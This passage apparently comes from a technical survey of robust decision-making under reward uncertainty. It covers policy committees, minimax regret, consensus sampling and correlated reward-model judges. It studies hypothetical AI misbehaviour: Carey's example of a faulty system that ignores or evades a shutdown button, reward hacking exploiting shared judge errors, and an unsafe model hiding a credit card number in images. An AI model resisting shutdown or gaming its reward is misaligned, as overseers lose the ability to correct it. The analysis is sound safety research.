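The first difference is the *coverage gap* and the second is the *selection loss*. A committee of A and B has no coverage gap under R1 or R2, but has a gap of 3 under R3, where the best action is E. Adding E closes the gap. The selection loss can still be as high as 8, for example if the system picks B when R1 is true. So {A, B} guarantees a regret of at most 3, and {A, B, E} guarantees zero regret, only if the system always picks the best member.

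### How many policies a committee needs

A committee has no coverage gap if it contains an optimal policy for every reward hypothesis. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set. If the set contains only R1, R2 and R3, the nondominated actions are A, B and E. D is not one of them, even though no other action does at least as well under all three hypotheses.

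Regan and Boutilier's sets also contain every weighted average of their members, which makes D useful to the committee again. Under an even average of R1 and R2, D is worth 7, while A and B are worth 6 each. If the true reward can be any weighted average, a committee without D can lose up to 1.5. The largest loss occurs when the weights are half on R3 and a quarter each on R1 and R2, where D is worth 4.5 and A, B and E are each worth 3. Allowing averages can widen a committee's coverage gap, but it never raises the worst-case regret of a single policy, because a policy's regret under an average is at most the average of its regrets.

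The nondominated policies also help in computing minimax regret. Finding a policy's worst-case regret means searching over reward functions and rival policies. The strongest rival under the regret-maximizing reward function is optimal for that function and therefore nondominated, so the search can ignore dominated rivals.

A problem with |S| states and |A| actions can have up to |A|^|S| nondominated policies, as Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. In practice, the number depends mainly on how many parameters describe the reward. In random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 2 nondominated policies with two reward parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. With a reward based on two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11.

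Most of these policies add little. Suppose the best policy on the full list never beats the best policy on a shorter list by more than ε. Regan and Boutilier prove that minimizing worst-case regret against only the shorter list yields a policy whose worst-case regret against the full list is within 2ε of the minimum. ε is also the largest coverage gap of a committee made up of the policies on the shorter list. Oh and Kim's tests with 64 states and four reward parameters had an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, but about 72 chosen by Regan and Boutilier's method were enough to compute minimax regret to within 5 percent.

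The set of policies worth keeping also changes as evidence rules out reward functions. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier simulated a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, and kept fewer than 5 percent of the nondominated policies. With a fixed set, the guaranteed regret stalled at about 18 percent of its starting value. It fell to zero when they repeatedly dropped policies that a caregiver's answers had ruled out and added new ones.

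### Covering most tasks

A developer limited to three or four policies may have to leave some hypotheses uncovered. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) studies which ones to leave out. It assumes that tasks, each with its own reward function, come from a probability distribution. A committee is an *(ε, 1 − δ)-cover* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its best member comes within ε of the optimal value for a randomly drawn task. For instance, if R3 has a probability of 0.1, A and B form a (0, 0.9)-cover. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on worst-case regret because it allows any loss on the remaining fraction δ of tasks.

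Ge and colleagues fix the number of policies K and the tolerance ε, then try to minimize δ. Suppose five tasks require a robot to run at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it is within 1 of the target. Two policies, running at 11 and 21, handle four of the five tasks. *K-means*, a standard clustering method, instead minimizes the total squared distance from tasks to their cluster centres, so with two clusters it puts 100 in one and the remaining four speeds in the other. The resulting policies run at 16 and 100, so only the task at 100 succeeds.

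PACMAN describes each task by a list of parameters, picks K representative points in parameter space and trains one policy on the tasks nearest to each point. If two reward functions have parameters within ε of each other and rewards change at a limited rate as the parameters change, a policy optimal for one is nearly optimal for the other. The loss is at most twice the largest difference in total reward between the two functions, for the same reason that 2e appears in the covering inequality.

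Choosing the representatives is hard when tasks have many parameters, even if K is 1. Ge and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee coverage within a factor of n^(1−t) of the best possible for n tasks, for any t above zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns any network into a covering problem. Each node becomes a task with one parameter per node, set to 0 for the node itself, 1.5ε for its neighbours and 2.5ε for all other nodes. Two tasks can share a representative only if they differ by at most 2ε in every parameter, which happens only if their nodes are connected. Covering the most tasks therefore means finding the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another, which is hard even to approximate.

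With few parameters, the *greedy intersection algorithm* does better. Around each task it draws a box containing every point within ε. Any point where boxes overlap can represent all the tasks whose boxes meet there, just as the speed 11 serves both 10 and 12. The algorithm finds the point where the most boxes overlap, removes the tasks it covers and repeats this K times. Each pick covers at least 1/K of what the best K points cover and the algorithm has so far missed, apart from sampling error. After K picks, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the best coverage is still missing, which is always below 37 percent. In full, with n sampled tasks, the guarantee is:

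coverage ≥ 0.63 × (best coverage − Kβ), with probability at least 1 − α, if n ≥ 9 ln(5/α) / (2β²)

If the best committee of three policies covers 95 percent of tasks and α and β are both 0.05, about 8,300 sampled tasks guarantee a coverage of only 51 percent. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so for larger problems Ge and colleagues use a gradient-based search that has no such guarantee.

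The committee performed much better in experiments than the bound suggests. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the tasks were to make a cheetah-like robot run at a given speed or a humanoid move in a given direction. Ge and colleagues trained three policies on 100 tasks and tested them on new ones after brief adaptation. On the running tasks, where higher scores are better, the committee scored −54, compared with −138 for the best of four other methods. On the humanoid tasks, it scored 2,087, compared with 1,706. The robot-arm tasks in Meta-World have no natural parameters, so Ge and colleagues used a language model to turn a written description of each task into 50 numbers. After training on 30 tasks and adapting to 20 new ones, the committee succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best alternative.

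They also compared ways of grouping the Meta-World tasks. Without adaptation, their method reached a success rate of 48 percent, against 30 percent for an improved version of k-means and 33 percent for the best other method. These scores assume that the committee's best member is always chosen for each task. Once the committee covered all the training tasks, adding more policies left fewer tasks to train each one on, and the policies did worse on new tasks.

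### Who picks the policy

In the example, suppose a system with A, B and E picks the right one with probability p and otherwise picks the worst one. Its largest expected regret is 8(1 − p), compared with 3 for the single compromise D. The system therefore has the better guarantee only if p is above 62.5 percent.

The simplest way to choose is to try every policy. Suppose each trial gives a score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the policy with the best average over N trials is within β of the best member with probability at least 1 − α if:

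N ≥ 2 ln(2K/α) / β²

For β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this takes about 960 trials of each policy when there are three policies and about 1,420 when there are 30. The number of trials does not depend on the number of states and actions, because the system chooses from a short list instead of learning a new policy. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks made of many steps. If the committee is an (ε, 1 − δ)-cover, the chosen policy is within ε + β of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ − α. Their version assumes that the starting state changes a policy's long-run total reward by at most H, and it works only for β above 2H, however many trials the system runs.

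Trying every policy is slow, and one trial can carry information about several. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) keeps a probability for each known type of task and updates these probabilities after every trial using a *signal*, any observation correlated with how well a policy performs. Suppose the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and a user complains with probability 0.1 when the system uses the right policy and 0.8 otherwise. If the system tries A and the user complains, the probability of R1 drops from 33 to 6 percent, while R2 and R3 rise to 47 percent each. B now has an expected value of 4.8 and E of 3, so a system that picks the highest expected value tries B next. Rosman and colleagues measure regret against the best policy in the library, so this includes the selection loss but not the coverage gap.

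Both methods need an observation that depends on the true objective. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the simulator supplies the correct reward for each task, so the system only has to run the policies and compare scores. If the reward function is in doubt, the score from a trial may be wrong, and more trials would then only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The information has to come from somewhere else, such as a user who judges the results.

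A learned reward model can still help choose a member of the committee. If its estimate of every member's value is within e of the true value, picking the member with the highest estimate gives a selection loss of at most 2e. This is the covering inequality again, but the condition is much easier to meet because the model has to be accurate only on K known policies. Optimizing the model over all policies requires it to be accurate on every policy, including strange ones that nobody has examined.

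### Committees that mirror disagreement

When people want different things, each user can choose among the committee's policies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose learning several weighted reward functions and training a policy for each. Their criterion, *pairwise calibration*, is that for any two answers to a prompt, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first answer higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. A committee is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between these two numbers is at most ε on average. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one answer, a single reward function puts a weight of either 1 or 0 on that answer, so its squared error is at least 0.09. Ten equally weighted reward functions can match the 70 percent exactly if seven of them score that answer higher.

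A small committee is enough to keep the calibration error low, however many annotators and prompts there are. The proof draws k annotators at random and gives equal weight to k reward functions, each matching one annotator's preferences. If a share p of all annotators prefers the first answer, the share among the k drawn has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average calibration error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw does that well. With 25 members the error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical discrepancy of 10 percentage points.

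This proves that a good committee exists but gives no practical way to find it, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated committee is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, they train reward functions one after another, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four reward functions were usually enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could, even one that always sided with the majority.

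Calibration on pairs does not determine which answers the policies will produce. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. The annotators then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if the rankings were y, x, z and z, x, y. A committee trained on these votes could contain either pair of rankings, so its policies could produce either x and z or y and z. We could distinguish the two cases only by asking annotators about all three answers at once.

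Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or a merged one, letting them pick a policy, or drawing a policy at random according to the weights. In the running example, suppose R1, R2 and R3 describe what 50, 30 and 20 percent of users want, and their scales are comparable. The average value is 8.6 if every user gets the policy that suits them and 6.0 if everyone gets D. It is only 4.6 if the system draws A, B or E at random with those weights, because many users receive a policy meant for someone else. Random draws preserve variety, which may be the aim in story writing, but they limit regret poorly.

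### Acting only on agreement

A system may have nobody to make the choice, and may suspect that some of its policies are dangerous without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a rule for this case. It needs k models, each of which can produce outputs and report how likely it was to produce any given output. The user sets s, the number of models to rely on, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt works as follows:

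1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
3. Accept y with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the system rejects all R outputs, it abstains. An output that only one model would produce has small values in the numerator and a large one in the denominator, so the system nearly always rejects it.

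The proof that this limits risk is short. The chance of drawing y in one attempt is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio cancels that average, so the chance of drawing and accepting y is the average of its s smallest probabilities. This is no larger than the average over any particular group of s models. Adding up over all harmful outputs, the risk of one attempt is at most the average risk of any s models, including the s safest. With up to R attempts:

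probability of a harmful output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

Nobody has to know which models are safe or which outputs are harmful. A "harmful" output could mean one with hidden malicious code that no inspection would find, or any output that is bad under the true reward function.

Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Take three models and s = 2, with two acceptable outputs and one harmful one:

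| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Model 3, unsafe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.225 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Picking a model at random and using its output would cause harm 31 percent of the time. With consensus sampling, Z is 0.455, and the results depend on the number of attempts:

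| Attempts allowed (R) | Abstains | Harmful output | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 10% |

The actual risk levels off because it cannot exceed the average risk of the s safest models divided by Z, here 0.01/0.455. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can have both a lower abstention rate and a smaller worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk. Any other rule that never abstains gives some output a higher probability than theirs does. The other rule does worse if that output is the harmful one and the safe models are the s models least likely to produce it.

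Z is large only if the safe models often produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure the *overlap* of two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and adding these up. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 guarantees that Z is at least 0.1. The system then abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which falls below 10 percent after 22 attempts. At that point the bound on harm is 22 times the safe models' average risk, so the method suits harms that safe models almost never cause.

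Long texts can have far less overlap than this. Suppose two harmless models differ only in style, and at each of 500 independent points one chooses the first of two wordings with probability 0.6 and the other chooses it with probability 0.4. Their overlap is 0.8 at a single point but about 0.000006 over the whole text. If the third model gives no probability to ordinary texts, Z is half of that, and the system would need about 300,000 drafts on average to accept one. Kalai and colleagues point out that real models may keep to a style once they have started, which would slow this decline, but they also cite experiments in which models trained in the same way had little overlap. High overlap is easier to reach with short answers, and for a yes-or-no decision it means that the models tend to agree on the answer.

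Their image experiment avoided the problem by using the same image generator for both safe sources. The third source hid a credit card number in its pictures. With R = 4, none of the 30 outputs contained a hidden number and the system never abstained. Identical safe sources give a Z of about one half here, so the formula predicts an abstention rate of about 6 percent, or about two in 30. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic when overlap is ideal, but does not show that separately trained models would overlap enough.

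This method is badly suited to a committee built so that a policy can be chosen later. A, B and E cover all three hypotheses because they differ, but no two of them ever take the same action, so a system that requires two to agree would always abstain. Kalai and colleagues count abstaining as safe, but if it means doing nothing, as E does, the regret is 7 when R1 or R2 is true. The method also does not protect against errors the models share, because an output that every model is likely to produce is likely to be accepted.

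A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), replaces abstention with a fallback that chooses among the rejected outputs. This increases the bound on harm by the probability of reaching the fallback multiplied by the fallback's risk.

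## Proofs of where hedging fails

Consensus sampling fails when every model is likely to produce the same bad output. Hedging can also fail when no single policy does tolerably well under all the reward hypotheses, when the true reward is unlike any of them, or when the hypotheses have no common scale.

### When no compromise exists

Hedging worked in the three-hypothesis example because D was tolerable under R1, R2 and R3. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set of hypotheses contains both a reward function and its negation. The proof uses *proportional regret*, which is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst attainable values. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it stays the same if someone doubles the reward function or adds a constant to it. Under R1 the four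 actions are worth between 2 and 10, so D's regret of 3 gives it a proportional regret of 3/8.

Negating a reward function R turns its best policy into its worst, so a policy with proportional regret x under R has proportional regret 1 − x under −R. For example, D's regret is 0.375 under R1 and 0.625 under −R1. The larger of the two regrets is always at least 1/2, and a coin toss between the best and worst policies for R has a regret of exactly 1/2 under both. The smallest worst-case loss across R and −R is therefore half the attainable value.

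Such a set arises naturally when a designer knows only that the reward in each state lies between 0 and 1. For every reward function R in the set, 1 − R is also in the set and ranks all policies in the opposite order. Turner's result then applies whenever the system has any meaningful choice to make.

The loss can be larger when many hypotheses each reward a different state. Suppose the system can move freely between n states, and each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 per step in its own state and 0 elsewhere. The shares of time spent in the states add up to 1, just as the probabilities of n separate actions do, so the earlier bound of 1 − 1/n applies too. Taking turns among the states is therefore no better than picking one at random and staying there.

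These results assume that the system never learns more about the objective. Suppose instead that a supervisor gives it the true reward function after t steps, and that it can always return to its starting state within k more steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor. At worst, the system does as badly as possible for t + k steps and then follows the best policy from its starting state, so it loses only those first steps' share of the total value. If t + k = 20, the bound is 18 percent with γ = 0.99 and 2 percent with γ = 0.999.

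This argument requires the first step to be reversible. If that step commits the system permanently to one of two options, and two hypotheses disagree about which is better, the correction comes too late. The argument also assumes that the system accepts correction, which is doubtful if its hypotheses are wrong.

### When the true reward is outside the set

Suppose the true reward is a fourth function, R4, under which A and B are worth 8, E is worth 6 and D is worth 0. A system that hedges over R1, R2 and R3 picks D, which has a regret of at most 3 under those three functions but 8 under R4. A system that committed to R1 would have picked A and had no regret. The covering inequality still holds, but it is useless here because even the closest hypotheses, R1 and R2, are wrong about D by 7 points, so the inequality allows a regret of up to 3 + 14 = 17.

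If R4 had been in the set, the best policy would have been to choose D with probability 4/9 and A and B with probability 5/18 each, with a worst-case regret of about 3.6. Including R4 would have raised the guaranteed regret only slightly, but the designer would have needed to identify R4 as a possibility beforehand.

A system can also exclude the true reward by misinterpreting the evidence. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and in its experiments better human models consistently led to better inferred rewards. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies systems that are wrong about which options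 a person was choosing from. It measures whether this mistake makes a system overconfident, which is the dangerous case for hedging because the system then stops guarding against other possible rewards.

One safeguard is to keep every hypothesis above a probability floor, however strong the evidence against it, but the system's regret then never stops growing. Suppose R1 is true and the evidence for it is overwhelming, but R2 and R3 each keep a probability of 25 percent. The expected value is 5.5 for A and 5.75 for D, so the system picks D and loses 3 points on every decision. With a floor of 5 percent, A has the highest expected value again, but a system that picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities would still lose an average of 0.75 points per decision, forever. Designers can avoid this loss by using the floor only to assess how bad a mistaken objective would be, and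 not to choose actions, but then the floor offers no protection. A floor also doesn't help with R4, which has no probability to raise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the programmer wrote the reward hypotheses incorrectly. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Earlier work had shown that such a machine has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence about the reward.

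In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of games, the system has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both numbers are above 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human recommends. Hedging between its two hypotheses changes nothing because it calculates a higher value for the risky action under both.

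The faulty system loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value. No game can pay more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Carey then looks at several ways to add a shutdown button:

- If the system may decide whether to obey, the faulty version ignores the button, because it expects to gain from continuing.
- If the programmer hard-codes obedience, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. The expected value rises to 0.9.
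- If the system can avoid the state in which the button works, the faulty version does so, and the expected value is negative again.
- If the system gets a large reward for shutting down, it avoids the loss, but it also shuts down when it is working properly and so achieves nothing.
- If shutting down pays as much as the system expects from continuing once it reaches the button, the result depends on whether avoiding the button has a small cost or a small benefit.

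The earlier theorems do not apply here because they assume that the system's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence. One way to check this assumption is to have the system follow orders for a trial period and defer permanently if it predicts them badly. This would catch many errors, but Carey points out that it fails if the system's model treats two different actions as the same one. The system would then predict every order perfectly and go on to take the worse action. Carey instead proposes a small, verified shutdown module that can override everything else, and a reward structure that gives the system no reason to disable it. Carey considers this design feasible but does not construct it. It would limit the damage from a bad set of hypotheses even if no one found the missing hypothesis.

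### When the members share an error

Committees of reward models face a similar problem if all their members are wrong in the same direction. Language-model training usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Scoring an answer 1 point too high therefore multiplies its weight by about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

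*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging can remove this distortion if the committee members' errors are unbiased. As the committee grows, the performance of a policy trained on its average score converges to that of a policy trained on the true reward. However, reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection a finite committee gives. They treat each judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus an error. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

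- variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J]
- effective number of judges = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as only 5/3, or about 1.67, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 2, because half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them.

A training process or a search makes things worse because it looks for high scores, and errors can produce high scores. Suppose the system generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then:

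expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v ln K)

Here v is the variance of the average error (strictly, a bound on its spread), and the formula leaves out any offset that applies equally to all answers to the same prompt. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the K answers, and the right-hand side bounds the expected size of that largest error. With unit variance for each judge, the bounds are:

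| Judges | Effective number | v | Bound for 16 answers | Bound for 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 2.58 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| Five, independent | 5 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.49 |

With unlimited correlated judges, the bound for 256 answers is thus the same as the bound for 16 answers with a single judge. The expected regret relative to the best of the K answers is at most twice the bound in the table, because a worse answer is chosen over a better one only if the difference between their errors makes up for the difference in quality, and either error can be extreme.

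Disagreement between the judges does not reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 and every judge may have overrated it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by shifting any pattern of errors from the judges to the true quality, which leaves every score unchanged. A system that treats agreement as a sign of safety can even become more confident as its scores get worse. When the correlation among five judges rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their expected disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.08, while the variance of their average error rises from 0.60 to 0.92.

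Simulations with normally distributed errors stayed within the bounds in all 120 combinations of committee size, correlation and number of answers. But the bounds were loose. The average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its bound, and the average regret never exceeded 12 percent of its bound.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, using a separate Llama-based model to measure quality. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. When choosing among 32 answers from one small language model, the four judges overstated the winner's quality by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single judge, but regret fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of using more judges from that of using different ones. The quality measure is also a problem, because any error in the Llama-based model looks like an error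 that all the judges share, so the four judges may be equivalent to more than 1.5 independent ones. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such models on open-ended prompts, their scores had a correlation of −0.21.

Afrin and Shihab ran a cleaner test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They formed all 31 possible committees from five judges and had each choose among up to 32 answers per problem. When all five judges chose among 32 answers by average score, they picked a correct one on 10 percent of the 120 test problems, while perfect selection would have reached about 37 percent. Five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting the judges by their error correlations did not clearly beat the plain average. The model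 that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

Larger committees of language models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

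Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the scores, and logic can provide some of it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show two models a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. But the method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as both being right, so models that rarely contradict themselves can still share many errors.

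Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err 20 percent of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgments from their internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Making the members of an ensemble more accurate may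 therefore help more than making them more varied.

### When the scales are not comparable

Multiplying R3 by ten moved the minimax regret choice from D to E. Rescaling can also change the choice when the system weights hypotheses by credence, so a hypothesis with a credence of 10 percent can determine the action purely through its units. With credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the system picks A. Multiplying R3 by ten gives D the highest expected value, at 8.3 against 8.2 for A, and multiplying it by 100 gives E the highest, at 32.7.

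Philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) examines ways to put theories on a common scale by using a statistic of each theory's own values. The table applies five of them to the running example, dividing each hypothesis's values by the statistic:

| Statistic | R1 and R2 | R3 | Worst-case regret of D | Worst-case regret of E |
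|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Best minus mean | 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| Mean minus worst | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Mean difference between two options | 3.5 | 1.38 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation | 3.20 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 2.19 |

D has the smallest worst-case regret of the four actions on every scale, and multiplying R3 by ten no longer changes the result. Turner's proportional regret applies the first of these methods to all the available policies.

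There is no agreement on which method is best. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* checks the five statistics for four desirable properties, and only the range has all four. For example, adding an exact copy of an existing option leaves the range unchanged but can change each of the other statistics. The 2020 paper prefers equal variance, arguing that it comes closest to giving every theory an equal say. Suppose one theory gives 50 of 100 options a value of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives a value of 1 to only one option. Their ranges are equal, but the first theory distinguishes between far more pairs of options. Equalizing the variance compensates for this by giving the second theory's one preference about five times as much weight.

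All five methods depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose a new action is worth −90 under R1 and R2 and 0 under R3. No sensible system would take it, but it widens the range of both R1 and R2 from 8 to 100. On the new scale, D's worst-case regret is 0.33 and E's is 0.07, so a system that must pick one action now picks E. The other four methods lead to the same switch.

Calculating the scale separately for each decision makes this worse. With only two options, all these methods give each theory's preference the same strength, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. If three equally likely theories rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every such method can produce cycles, and recommends fixing the scale across all the decisions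 the system might face.

Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalization and several other approaches that avoid direct comparisons between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. This can happen when each decision has a separate scale. Suppose each of three decisions offers a change that gains 1 point under two theories and loses 3 under the third, with a different theory losing each time. Each change wins because two theories favor it and only one opposes it, but the three changes together score 1 point lower under every theory.

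In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against looking for a single scale. A fixed exchange rate between a population's total wellbeing and its average wellbeing might seem balanced today, but if technology allowed a much larger population, the total could swamp the average. Eckersley also draws on impossibility theorems from ethics, in which several plausible principles each rank one outcome above another and the rankings form a loop. No complete ranking can satisfy every principle, so a system with one fixed objective function must violate at least one. Eckersley therefore recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions keep their objectives explicitly uncertain.

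One way to do this is to leave some comparisons undecided. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such loop must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks the loop somewhere, so the probabilities of violating the individual principles add up to at least 1. In a loop of four comparisons, at least one principle therefore has at least a 25 percent chance of being violated.

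The system still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This avoids choosing an arbitrary scale, but the system may have to ask very often. In the running example, a system that ranked two actions only when R1, R2 and R3 agreed would leave all six pairs undecided.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives. This remains unproved, and Carey's example gives a reason for caution. The faulty system in that example was uncertain about its objective but still ignored the human, because both of its hypotheses favoured the same action.

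### Conditions under which hedging helps

These failures suggest four conditions that a designer can check, at least in part:

- **A good compromise exists.** Some policy must have a much lower worst-case regret than the policies that suit single hypotheses. If there is none, the system needs a way to learn more about the objective, and should avoid irreversible actions until it does.
- **The set contains a hypothesis close to the truth.** The guarantee for hedging is better than the guarantee for a single learned model only if the worst-case regret plus twice the set's distance from the truth is less than twice the model's distance from the truth.
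- **The members' errors are mostly independent.** The designer has to measure this against outside evidence, such as answers that a program can check, and on the kinds of outputs that training or search will produce.
- **The choice does not depend on an arbitrary scale.** Among the single actions in the example, D remains the minimax regret choice until someone multiplies R3 by more than 7 or R1 by more than about 2.7. If the plausible scales differ by more than that, the designer has to justify one of them or have the system ask.

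## How robust and pessimistic methods relate to hedging

Minimax regret is one of several rules that keep a set of hypotheses and plan for the least favourable one. Robust optimization and pessimistic learning do the same, but they measure "least favourable" against a different benchmark. For each policy π, all these rules compute

score(π) = min over all R in the set of [V(π, R) − b(R)]

and pick the policy with the highest score. Maximin sets the benchmark b(R) to zero, and minimax regret sets it to the value of the best policy under R. A designer can also use the value of a *baseline policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving, such as the one already in use. The rule then maximizes the smallest gain over the baseline.

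In the running example, A is worth 10, 2 and 0 under R1, R2 and R3, B is worth 2, 10 and 0, D is worth 7, 7 and 2, and E is worth 3 throughout. The scores are:

| Benchmark | A | B | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | E |
| Value of E | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | E |
| Value of a coin toss between A and B | −4 | −4 | 1 | −3 | D |
| Best value under each hypothesis (minimax regret) | −8 | −8 | −3 | −7 | D |

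With E as the baseline, the rule keeps E, because every other action is worse under R3. This matches maximin's choice only because E has the same value under every hypothesis. If the baseline is instead a coin toss between A and B, the rule switches to D, which is at least 1 point better than the coin toss under every hypothesis. Maximin still picks E, which is 3 points worse than the coin toss under R1 and R2.

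### The baseline guarantee

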